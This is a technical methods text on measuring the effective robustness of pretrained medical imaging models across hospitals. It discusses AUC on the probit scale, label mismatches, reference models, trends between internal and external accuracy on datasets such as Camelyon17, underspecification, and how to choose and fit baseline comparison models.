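A model's AUC can stay the same on new patients even when its coefficients no longer fit them, because AUC also depends on how much the patients vary. In one simulation in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016), the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 because the new patients resembled one another more, although the relation between predictor and outcome had not changed. In another, the new patients varied more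 but the predictor had become less informative. The two changes cancelled out and the AUC stayed at 0.92, although it would have reached 0.96 if the model's coefficients had still been right.

van Amsterdam offers a related check on the choice of hospital. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and in diagnosis it should change when prevalence does. If the AUC and calibration both hold steady, the two hospitals may be too alike to test anything.

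### AUC on the probit scale

Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues predicts a straight line for accuracy on the probit scale. A short derivation extends the argument to the AUC.

Suppose that a model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, centred on m for diseased patients and on −m for healthy ones. With the threshold at the midpoint, zero, each group's centre lies m/s standard deviations from it, so, as in the Gaussian model,

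accuracy = Φ(m/s).

For the AUC, take one patient from each group and subtract the healthy patient's score from the diseased patient's. The difference has mean 2m and standard deviation √2·s. The AUC is the chance that it is positive:

AUC = Φ(2m / (√2·s)) = Φ(√2·m/s).

The probit of the AUC is therefore √2 times the probit of the accuracy. If moving to another hospital multiplies every model's m/s by the same factor k, it multiplies both probits by k, so the baseline line has slope k for either metric. If the accuracy line also has intercept b, the AUC line has intercept √2·b.

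In the earlier example with a slope of 0.7, where accuracy falls from 90% to 81.5%, the AUC falls from 0.965 to 0.898. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, the normality assumption requires only that some order-preserving rescaling makes both groups normal with equal spread.

The AUC also gives cleaner points for the line. Suppose that a new scanner raises all of a model's scores by c. The AUC stays the same, but accuracy at the old threshold becomes

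½[Φ((m + c)/s) + Φ((m − c)/s)],

which is always lower than before. If c equals one standard deviation, the model with 90% accuracy drops to 80% while its AUC stays at 0.965. Because c can differ between models with equal internal accuracy, plots of accuracy can show scatter that has nothing to do with how well the models rank patients.

Averaging AUCs over several findings can make one model seem more robust than another even when both follow the same line on each finding. For example, a model with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.75 on two findings has the same average, 0.85, as a model that scores 0.85 on both. After a shift with k = 0.7, the first averages 0.778 and the second 0.766, so the first seems slightly more robust. Fitting a separate line for each finding is safer.

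### Matching labels and findings

The hospitals' labels may also differ in quality. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, whereas the two external test sets, from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, had labels agreed by three or five radiologists.

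For the convolutional network, DenseNet-121, the macro AUC (the average over findings) fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The second network, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern. Chapagai and colleagues consider the rise consistent with the cleaner labels in Hanoi. The type of image may also have contributed, since all the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images were taken from front to back.

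The effect of wrong labels on the AUC is easy to estimate. Let a be the share of positive labels that are wrong and b the share of negative labels that are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the model's scores, then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

A true AUC of 0.893 would appear as about 0.83 if a and b added up to 16%. Errors at that rate in the NIH labels could account for the whole rise in Hanoi. Real labelling errors probably concentrate in ambiguous cases, so this estimate is rough.

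Random labelling errors lower the measured AUC equally for all models with the same true AUC, so the line fitted to the baseline models can account for them. Systematic errors are more troublesome because a pretrained model may learn them to a different degree from the baseline models. If the same software labelled the training images and the internal test images, a model gains internal accuracy by learning the software's systematic errors, and this gain disappears when radiologists label the external cases. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, based on a large comparison of chest X-ray datasets, that poor generalisation comes from a shift in the labels and not in the images.

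The best remedy is to use the same reference standard on both axes, for instance by having one panel of radiologists label a sample from each hospital. Both axes should also cover the same findings. DenseNet-121's internal AUC was 0.847 over all 14 NIH findings, 0.857 over the eight that Stanford also labelled, and 0.829 over the ten that could be tested in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues used the matching subset each time. If they had compared the 14-finding average with the Stanford result, the drop would have been 0.023 instead of 0.033, only because the two averages covered different findings.

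Labels with the same name are not comparable if their definitions differ. On a radiologist's advice, Rafferty and Rajan counted "lung lesion" in two datasets and "mass" or "nodule" in two others as lung cancer. Google's comparison of pretrained chest X-ray models also has mismatched labels.

Such choices may matter more than the change of hospital. Rafferty and Rajan also trained models on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford. Their seven networks scored between 0.484 and 0.538, close to guessing, while the two networks of Chapagai and colleagues scored above 0.80 in tests between the same two hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan used software-extracted labels for Stanford, but random label errors alone could produce a gap that large only if a and b added up to about 94%. The studies also differed in the findings they covered, how they selected images and how they trained their networks,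 and neither shows which difference was responsible.

### Measuring the difficulty of the external cases

Even when the labels match, one hospital's cases may be harder than another's. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world distribution shifts, illustrates this with photographs of wheat. Densely packed wheat heads are harder to detect, so a detector trained in Europe might do badly in North America if the wheat there is more densely packed, even if the European training data were not the cause.

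*WILDS* recommends keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. In the ideal version, researchers train a reference model on data from the external site and test it on other patients from that site. This splits the drop in two:

drop = [internal accuracy − reference accuracy] + [reference accuracy − external accuracy].

The first bracket estimates the difference in difficulty between the two test sets, and the second estimates the loss from having trained elsewhere.

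Rafferty and Rajan's results allow this calculation because they trained the same networks on each of four datasets. Nieboer and colleagues' results also allow it, because they took a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury and refitted it in each of 14 other groups of patients. The table gives two examples from each study, all in AUC.

| Model and external data | Internal | External | Reference | Drop | Due to difficulty | Due to training elsewhere |
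|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S, from Stanford to PadChest (Spain) | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.941 | −0.045 | −0.117 | 0.072 |
| EfficientNetV2-S, from PadChest to NIH | 0.941 | 0.807 | 0.920 | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.113 |
| Brain injury model, SLIN study | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Brain injury model, HIT I study | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

The model trained at Stanford performed better in Spain than at Stanford, but a model trained in Spain performed even better there. The brain injury model likewise seemed to transfer perfectly to the HIT I patients, but refitting it would have improved performance by 0.07. In the SLIN study its performance fell by 0.03, and refitting recovered none of that loss. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* shows how much the attainable AUC can vary between populations. Each population's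 locally built model did at least as well there as any model from elsewhere, yet its AUC was 0.804 in one population and 0.575 in another.

The reference is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Its accuracy depends on the amount of local training data, and PadChest supplied 20,817 images while Stanford supplied 14,180. It can also learn local labelling habits. Nieboer and colleagues refitted and tested their model on the same patients, which slightly overstates the reference's performance.

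Few hospitals have enough labelled scans to train a reference model on their own data alone. *WILDS* therefore often replaces part of the original training data with external data and keeps the total size about the same. On the wheat images, a detector trained on such a mixture scored 63.3% in the new regions, compared with 49.6% for one trained without images from those regions. A mixed reference may be somewhat too weak because it has to fit both sources.

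The reference is not part of the formula for ρ, but it helps us interpret the result. If the baseline models already match the reference on external data, as in the SLIN study, pretraining has little room to improve on them, and we learn little about its value from a ρ near zero. Such a result is a more meaningful failure when the reference is far ahead.

Radiologists can also provide a reference. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) took eight models trained on Stanford X-rays and tested them on 420 X-rays from the NIH, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels. On enlarged hearts, the models' average fell from 0.643 on Stanford images to 0.517 on NIH images. Radiologists' scores on the same images fell from 0.566 to 0.492, so more than half of the models' loss could come from harder cases or a different prevalence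 rather than poor generalisation. The comparison is less exact because different radiologists read the two sets.

### Reporting ranking and threshold separately

Chapagai and colleagues chose each model's thresholds on NIH data and kept them at the other hospitals. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, as it flagged one of the 121 patients with edema. Its AUC was still 0.83, so it generally ranked patients with edema above those without.

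Edema was far more common in the Stanford test set (17% versus 2%), but prevalence alone cannot change sensitivity at a fixed threshold. The scores of patients with edema must have fallen relative to the threshold, by about 2.2 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. Sensitivity rose for other findings, such as atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), where the transformer's sensitivity went from 0.495 to 0.700 at Stanford.

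Rafferty and Rajan also kept their models' original thresholds, and most of the models flagged too many patients instead of too few. When EfficientNetV2-S was tested on PadChest instead of Stanford, its AUC rose, and its sensitivity rose from 0.827 to 0.983. But its specificity fell from 0.676 to 0.156, which lowered its F1 from 0.735 to 0.317. The model would therefore appear much worse on PadChest if a study reported only F1, but better if it reported only AUC.

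In Rafferty and Rajan's experiments, F1 and the AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity) fell more, and more often, than the AUC. They take this to mean that a change of hospital damages calibration and the detection of positive cases more than it damages ranking. This is plausible for F1, which depends on the threshold. But the AUPRC depends only on ranking and prevalence, so poor calibration can't lower it.

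AUC and AUPRC also have different scales. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which averages one sixth over the six labels in each of these datasets. The AUPRC therefore has further to fall. When ResNet50 moved from PadChest to Stanford, its AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.642 and its AUPRC from 0.811 to 0.214. The AUPRC fell more even after adjusting for scale, with the model losing 93% of its advantage over guessing in AUPRC and 68% in AUC. This is probably because AUPRC gives more weight to the highest-scoring patients, where false positives lower precision most.

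The AUC can also stay steady when the predicted risks are wrong. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports that a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy had an AUC of 0.708 in the original patients and 0.718 in 100 new ones. However, the actual odds of inflammation in the new group were only about a third of what the model predicted.

For effective robustness, the AUC for each finding is usually the better choice for the axes, because it keeps the choice of threshold from affecting the measured benefit of pretraining. A report should also give sensitivity and specificity, both at the original threshold and after adjusting it to the new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues advise re-tuning thresholds on a local sample before use. That sample must not include any test patients, and the baseline models need the same adjustment as the pretrained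 one. Without local labels, Godau and colleagues' method can recalibrate a model from an estimate of the new prevalence, but it assumes that the images within each class have not changed. The edema result shows that this assumption can fail badly.

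## Checking whether internal accuracy predicts external accuracy at all

Effective robustness (ρ) has a clear meaning only if the baseline models form a trend. Software can fit a line to any set of points, but if internal accuracy doesn't predict external accuracy, a model's distance from that line is just its external accuracy minus the baseline average. The analysis therefore starts with a scatter plot of external accuracy against internal accuracy, with one point per baseline model.

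The R² of the fitted line indicates how far we can trust it. The baseline models' spread around the line is √(1 − R²) times their overall spread in external accuracy. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, so the spread around the line is only 6% of the overall spread, and even a small distance from the line stands out. With an R² of 0.40, it is 77%, and a pretrained model would have to be far above the line for us to rule out ordinary scatter.

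R² also falls when the baseline models are too similar in internal accuracy. If a line has an R² of 0.95 and we keep only the models in the middle quarter of the internal accuracy range, R² drops to about 0.54, even though the scatter around the line hasn't changed. A few networks with nearly equal internal AUCs may therefore show no trend, even if a more varied set would.

### Five patterns in the scatter plot

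Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and compared internal with external accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. External accuracy rose with internal accuracy for only some of the pairs. For the others, external accuracy varied widely among networks with similar internal accuracy, stayed about the same as internal accuracy rose, or showed no trend. It never fell systematically as internal accuracy rose, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, later found cases where it did. They also suggest a likely cause for each pattern.

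| Pattern | Likely cause | What it means for a claim about pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | ρ can be calculated |
| Vertical band: similar internal accuracy, very different external accuracy | Underspecification: the training data do not settle which features a model relies on | There is no usable line, so compare external accuracy directly, over many training runs |
| Flat band of very low external accuracy | Severe shift | The baseline models learned nothing that transfers; a pretrained model well above the band would be a notable exception |
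| No trend | Underspecification in a harder task | ρ is mostly scatter |
| Falling line | Features that help internally mislead externally | ρ can be calculated, but it may favour a worse model |

Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of network designs by external accuracy looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. They argue from this that a vertical band doesn't only mean the internal test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it did, the same designs should do best externally on every dataset.

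A flat band is a reason to check the data before concluding anything about pretraining. Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks formed a flat band when they were trained on NIH X-rays and tested on Stanford X-rays. Other networks transferred well between the same two hospitals, so the change of hospital alone can't explain the failure.

If the baseline line slopes downward, ρ can still be calculated, but a positive value no longer implies that a model does better externally than baseline models with lower internal accuracy. Suppose baseline models with 96% internal accuracy reach 80% externally, and those with 98% reach 70%. A pretrained model with 98% internal and 76% external accuracy has a ρ of +6 points, yet it is less accurate at the outside hospital than the baseline models with 96% internal accuracy.

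### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

The main medical example without a clear linear relationship between internal and external accuracy is Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Each image is a 96 × 96 pixel patch of tissue from a microscope slide, and the model decides whether the central part of the patch contains any tumour. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The external test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides from another hospital, where the staining and imaging differ. Both classes are equally common in every set, so differences in prevalence cannot distort the comparison of accuracies.

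Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of neural network from scratch on these patches, along with simpler models. Among models with 95% internal accuracy, external accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. They then tried several changes to see whether a linear relationship between internal and external accuracy would appear.

| Models | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
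|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using internal validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using external validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Trained with altered colours | 0.77 | 0.95 |

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Averaging each model over ten seeds should remove most of the variation due to chance, but it left R² unchanged for the models trained from scratch. Most of their scatter must therefore come from consistent differences between the types of model.

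ImageNet pretraining did not tighten the relation between internal and external accuracy. With an R² of 0.05, the spread around the line is 97% of the overall spread, so internal accuracy barely predicts how a pretrained model will do at the new hospital. The line for models trained from scratch is not much better as a baseline, and a study that measured one pretrained model against it would mostly be reporting scatter.

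Randomly changing the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining helped much more. It raised average external accuracy and reduced the spread. Single runs still fluctuated widely, but averaging over seeds removed most of that variation. These results suggest that the models trained without the colour changes had relied on colour to different degrees. Miller and colleagues warn that all the models trained with the colour changes had fairly high internal accuracy, so the tight trend may not extend to models with lower internal accuracy.

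The internal test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they do not measure accuracy on new patients, which may be part of the problem. In an early version of the wildlife camera dataset, some training and internal test photographs came from the same burst of shots. Networks pretrained on ImageNet then formed a nearly vertical band, with high internal accuracy and widely varying external accuracy. The trend was much clearer after the dataset's creators split the photographs by date. Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause, although some training settings also differed. A vertical band in a medical study is a reason to check whether any patient appears in both the training set and the internal test set.

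The effective size of the external test set is also smaller than its patch count, because patches from the same slide resemble each other. The usual correction for clustered data divides the number of patches by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of patches per slide, here about 8,500, and r is the correlation between a model's errors on two patches from the same slide. If r is 0.1, the 85,054 patches are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

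Miller and colleagues demonstrated the effect with photographs of aeroplanes and cats, building test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a small number of originals. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of distinct originals grew. Repetition in the training set mattered much less, and R² was still 0.89 with only two originals per class. Too few slides could therefore explain some of the scatter on Camelyon17, but hardly a range from 50% to 95%.

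### When more internal accuracy means less external accuracy

Teney and colleagues used the same tissue patches to study what happens within a single network. They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. (They call these networks "pretrained", but this is not the ImageNet pretraining that Miller and colleagues tested.) They froze every layer of each network except the last, which turns the network's features into a diagnosis. They then retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, or epochs, which gave 1,000 models.

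Models using different networks again differed in external accuracy even when their internal accuracy was the same. Within nearly every network, however, external accuracy fell as training continued and internal accuracy rose. The changes in internal accuracy were small, and some of the patterns were visible only in enlarged plots.

To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained last layers in groups of 24 with a loss that pushes the members of a group apart:

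loss = classification loss + λ × similarity between the classifiers.

The similarity term compares gradients, which indicate how strongly each classifier's output responds to each feature. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have aligned gradients and are penalized, which pushes them to use different features. The weight λ was 10. These models had a much wider range of internal accuracy, and the falling trend became obvious. In some networks, external accuracy rose with internal accuracy up to an intermediate level and then fell.

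An invented example shows how an ordinary study could miss this. Each cell gives internal and then external accuracy.

| Network | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96.0%, 90% | 96.5%, 88% | 97.0%, 86% |
| Q | 96.0%, 80% | 96.5%, 78% | 97.0%, 76% |
| R | 96.0%, 70% | 96.5%, 68% | 97.0%, 66% |

Every network loses four points of external accuracy for each point it gains internally. If we pool all nine results, the differences between networks hide this trend, and R² is only 0.04. If we keep only the results after ten epochs, the three points form a vertical band from 66% to 86%, and the trend disappears. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks in their real data and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, they got the kind of vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

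This is good evidence that a trade-off can happen, but not that it is common. The clearest cases come from a loss designed to produce unusual classifiers, and only the last layer varied within each network. Teney and colleagues identified the patterns by inspecting plots, and they say the frequency is hard to estimate. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets, covering text as well as images. The exception was the only medical dataset, where the task is to predict from hospital records whether a patient will soon be readmitted. Internal and external accuracy mostly rose together there.

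Wenzel and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion and advise developers to concentrate on raising internal accuracy, because it predicted external accuracy better than any other measure they could calculate from internal data. Their study is far broader and includes Camelyon17 among its datasets. But they chose four combinations of learning rate and training length from an initial search, making sure to include the best performers for each design. This choice suits a search for good models, but it makes a decline during training harder to see.

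The two findings are compatible. A network design with higher internal accuracy may usually do better at the outside hospital, while the last few epochs of training still make each network worse there. This matters for ρ because pretrained networks often learn a task faster than networks trained from scratch. After the same number of epochs, pretrained networks may be further past their peak external accuracy, in which case comparing the final models would understate the benefit of pretraining.

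Wenzel and colleagues also tested what predicts external accuracy after accounting for internal accuracy. They fitted a line for each pair of datasets and examined the distances from it, much as in calculating ρ. A network's ImageNet accuracy was among the strongest remaining predictors, so better pretraining may have some benefit beyond its effect on internal accuracy. However, none of the measures taken from internal data improved the prediction much, and the averages include datasets where the line fitted poorly.

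### What reverses the line

Teney and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, adding a misleading feature to a model can lower its internal error and raise its external error if the feature's link with the outcome changes enough between the two sources.

The Gaussian model used earlier for the baseline line gives a simple illustration. Suppose a classifier uses two features with a noise of one standard deviation each. The class centres for the first, the shape of the cells, lie at ±1.5 at every hospital. For the second, the colour of the stain, they lie at ±0.5 internally, but the signs are reversed at the outside hospital. If the classifier gives cell shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of w, then

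Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) = (1.5 + 0.5w) / √(1 + w²)

Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) = (1.5 − 0.5w) / √(1 + w²).

With no weight on colour (w = 0), accuracy is 93.3% at both hospitals. Training for internal accuracy raises w to 1/3, which increases internal accuracy by one point to its maximum of 94.3% but lowers external accuracy by 3.6 points to 89.7%. The best internal weight on colour is the colour signal divided by the shape signal, so pretraining could help by making cell shape easier to recognise, which would lower that weight.

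Wrong labels can have a similar effect. Sanyal and colleagues found that, in experiments with mislabelled satellite images, models with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy. They also prove when irrelevant features harm external accuracy in this way. The classifier must give weight to many such features, the shift must on average push against those weights, and the margins of the classifier's correct decisions must be small enough for the shift to overturn them. A network that memorises wrong labels easily meets the first condition, because the relevant features can't explain those labels. More training data may not help, since a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

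The satellite networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining did not prevent the reversal. But the researchers added label noise with a probability of 0.5, which is extreme, and tested no medical images. For hospital data with software-extracted labels, it is sensible to check whether the network fits every training label and whether an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) performs better on external data.

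The lack of a linear relationship between internal and external accuracy may also mean that the external data are a demanding test, as work by Salaudeen and colleagues on misspecified benchmarks implies. If they are right, researchers who try data from several outside hospitals and keep only the datasets with a strong linear relationship will tend to discard those that test robustness best.

A plot with no trend doesn't always indicate a good test, because too few slides or an overlapping internal test set can also destroy a trend. A clear overall trend may also not hold for every group of patients. Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets in which the trend reversed, so it is worth plotting large patient groups separately.

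### Retinal and skin models that differ only in their seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how much models can differ when their design and data are the same. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on internal data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on external data. One of them may also be excellent externally, but it can't be identified from internal accuracy. In the stain example, by contrast, the best internal model is necessarily worse on external data.

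Their first medical experiment used photographs of the retina. They took one network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, using images from the United States and India. The runs differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. They then tested the ten models on images from a type of camera not used for the training data.

The AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Smaller test sets give noisier results, and the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could get quite different risk estimates from these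 two models, and the usual internal checks would not have detected this.

The second experiment fine-tuned ten models to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). It provides weaker evidence than the first experiment. Accuracy varied between models more than chance would suggest for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03), but not for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), type III (2,619 images, p = 0.54) or type V (109 images, p = 0.42). One p-value of 0.03 among four is not surprising, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. The analysis also compares groups within the internal test set and does not use images from an outside hospital.

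Larger-scale pretraining does not reliably remove this variation. Using everyday photographs, D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained from scratch on ImageNet, with 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The standard deviation of internal accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points in both groups. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.5 points for the pretrained network and 0.2 for ResNet-50. The pretrained network also varied more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points against 0.8), but less on pixelated images (0.8 against 2.4).

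These standard deviations are small compared with the differences between ImageNet models of different quality, so a clear line can appear despite underspecification. A few tenths of a point on ObjectNet barely move a model off the line, whereas models with the same internal accuracy on Camelyon17 differ by tens of points in external accuracy.

The pretraining seed can matter too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. In a task of working out whom a pronoun referred to, the models' reliance on gender stereotypes depended partly on which of the five versions they came from. Developers of medical foundation models usually release a single version, so a difference in external accuracy between two released models may come from their pretraining data or method, or partly from chance variation between pretraining runs. Poyrazer,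 Yağcı and Erten's comparison of frozen networks for diabetic eye disease has the same limitation, because the results don't show how much another pretraining run would have changed the ranking.

### Testing for a line before calculating ρ

A study should therefore train each baseline model and each pretrained model several times, with different seeds, and save checkpoints throughout training. The scatter plot should include every checkpoint and connect those from the same run, so that a decline within one network is visible. Internal test patients must not appear in the training data. Margins of error should come from resampling whole patients or slides, because resampling individual patches would make the margins far too narrow.

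Three seeds are often too few. If external accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of five points, the difference in mean accuracy between pretrained and baseline models has a standard error of 4.1 points with three runs of each, and 2.2 points with ten. Even with ten runs of each, a true difference of two points could easily go unnoticed. A small number of external patients adds further uncertainty, which these figures don't include.

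If the baseline models form a rising line, both in the pooled plot and within individual networks, the researchers can calculate ρ. If they do not, using more varied baseline models or stopping training earlier may reveal a trend. On Camelyon17, stopping each run according to internal validation data raised R² from 0.39 to 0.77, although Miller and colleagues do not establish why. The researchers should apply any such change to both the baseline and pretrained models, and report the original plot too. Otherwise they could adjust the analysis until it produced the line they wanted.

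Sometimes no line fits the plot of external against internal accuracy, whatever the researchers try. Correlations are weak in prostate segmentation as well as in tissue slides. The report should then show the plot, give R² and the range of internal accuracies, and leave out ρ. Researchers can still report relative robustness (τ), the change in external accuracy when the same network gains pretraining, because it doesn't require a line fitted to baseline models. They can give its average over seeds, along with the spread and the worst run, since a hospital will install a single model. They can also compare pretrained and baseline models within a narrow band of internal accuracy if both groups have enough models there. These results can support the claim that pretraining helped at this hospital, but they can't show how much of the gain would have come from reaching the same internal accuracy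 another way.

Choosing a model by internal accuracy alone is risky in these cases. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other external datasets predicted external accuracy better than any internal measure did. A study with data from two outside hospitals can use one to choose the checkpoint and keep the other for the final test. If external accuracy falls as internal accuracy rises, the study should report each model's results at the final hospital for both the checkpoint with the highest internal accuracy and the checkpoint that did best at the hospital used for choosing. The difference between these results estimates how much external accuracy is lost by choosing the checkpoint in the usual way, by internal accuracy.

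## Choosing comparison models and fitting the baseline

Where internal accuracy does predict external accuracy, calculating effective robustness (ρ) takes five steps:

1. Collect baseline models that lack the pretraining under test.
2. Spread them over a wide range of internal accuracy that reaches at least as high as the pretrained model.
3. Convert both accuracies to the probit or logit scale.
4. Fit a straight line to the baseline models only.
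5. Convert the line's prediction for the pretrained model back to an ordinary accuracy, subtract it from the external accuracy the model actually reached, and give the result with an interval.

A line published by Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, shows the arithmetic. With logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), their line from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 is

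logit(external accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(internal accuracy) − 0.4896.

A model with 76% internal accuracy has a logit of 1.153. The baseline maps this to a logit of 0.574, which is a predicted accuracy of 64.0% on ImageNet-V2. If the model scores 66% there, its ρ is +2.0 points. For ImageNet, Andreassen and colleagues found an R² of 0.984 with untransformed accuracies, 0.995 with probit and 0.996 with logit, so the choice between probit and logit hardly matters.

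The fourth step excludes the pretrained model from the fit because it would pull the line towards itself. For example, if there are 20 baseline models and the pretrained model's internal accuracy is three standard deviations above their average, including it would shrink its measured distance from the line by a third.

### What counts as a baseline

Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to models trained on the standard ImageNet training set. The medical equivalent is a network trained from scratch on one hospital's scans, but almost every medical model starts from ImageNet weights. A study can therefore use any of three sets of baseline models, and the meaning of ρ depends on which one it uses.

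| Baseline models | Question that ρ answers |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Does pretraining add anything beyond higher internal accuracy? |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | Does the new pretraining add anything beyond the usual starting point? |
| Pretrained on other medical images | Do this model's particular data or method add anything beyond medical pretraining in general? |

A model can be robust relative to one baseline but not another. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the wildlife photographs on which Miller and colleagues had found a separate line for ImageNet-pretrained models. They drew one line for models trained from scratch and another for models pretrained on the full ImageNet, then varied the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on only 25,000 images were still well above the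 first line but below the second, so their ρ is positive against the from-scratch baseline and negative against the ImageNet baseline. With 5,000 pretraining images, the advantage over training from scratch roughly disappeared.

Pretraining on images that resemble those in the task isn't necessarily better. In the same study, pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave about as much effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, although the task was to recognise animals. For breast X-rays, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) found the best average external performance in models pretrained on mammograms with text, but the gains depended on the task and dataset. DINOv3, pretrained on web images, remained competitive, while pretraining on general radiology didn't consistently help. A mammography model's advantage could therefore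 look much larger against general-radiology models than against DINOv3.

For a new medical foundation model, the ImageNet baseline is usually more useful, because developers would otherwise use ImageNet weights. But a ρ of zero against it doesn't mean that pretraining is useless, since the baseline already includes whatever robustness ImageNet provides. A study that has the resources to fit both baselines should report both.

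A study should not pool groups of comparison models into one line without checking that the groups' lines agree. Suppose two groups each follow a line with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, but the ImageNet line is 0.15 higher and the ImageNet models average 0.5 more in internal accuracy on that scale. A line through the two group averages has a slope of 1.0. A new model on the ImageNet line, with internal accuracy 0.5 above the ImageNet average, would fall 0.15 below the pooled line. At an external accuracy of about 80%, the pooling alone would give this model an effective robustness (ρ) of roughly −4 points.

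The baseline should also include a model with the same network design and image resolution as the pretrained model. Taori and colleagues warn that on some shifts the expected external accuracy may depend on network design as well as internal accuracy.

### Widening the range of internal accuracy

If the baseline models have similar internal accuracies, the slope of the line can't be estimated precisely. The easiest ways to widen the range of accuracies are to train some models on fewer patients, use smaller networks and keep checkpoints from early in training.

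Shi and colleagues trained models on 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the data. If compute is proportional to the amount of data, training on all six subsets takes about as much compute as one and a half full runs. A medical study should draw these subsets by patient, not by image, and keep the mix of diseases the same. Otherwise the smaller subsets would introduce a distribution shift.

Early checkpoints require almost no extra computation, but they are safe only for some baselines. Andreassen and colleagues measured ρ after every epoch of training. Networks trained from scratch stayed close to the line. Pretrained networks rose above it in the middle of fine-tuning, then moved back toward it as training continued, even though their internal and external accuracy both kept rising. By the end, the advantage had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some of it remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R,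 the collection of paintings and cartoons. The advantage peaked higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets.

Early checkpoints of ImageNet-pretrained networks could therefore raise the middle of the baseline above the level that finished models reach. Training such networks to completion on smaller subsets is safer. However, when Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on wildlife photographs for 12 epochs, they found no trend in the networks' distances from the ImageNet line. A plot of distance against epoch would show whether there is a trend at a given hospital.

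The baseline also has to reach the pretrained model's internal accuracy, because the line becomes less certain away from the models that define it. If n baseline models have internal accuracies xᵢ with average x̄, and scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the line at x is

s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

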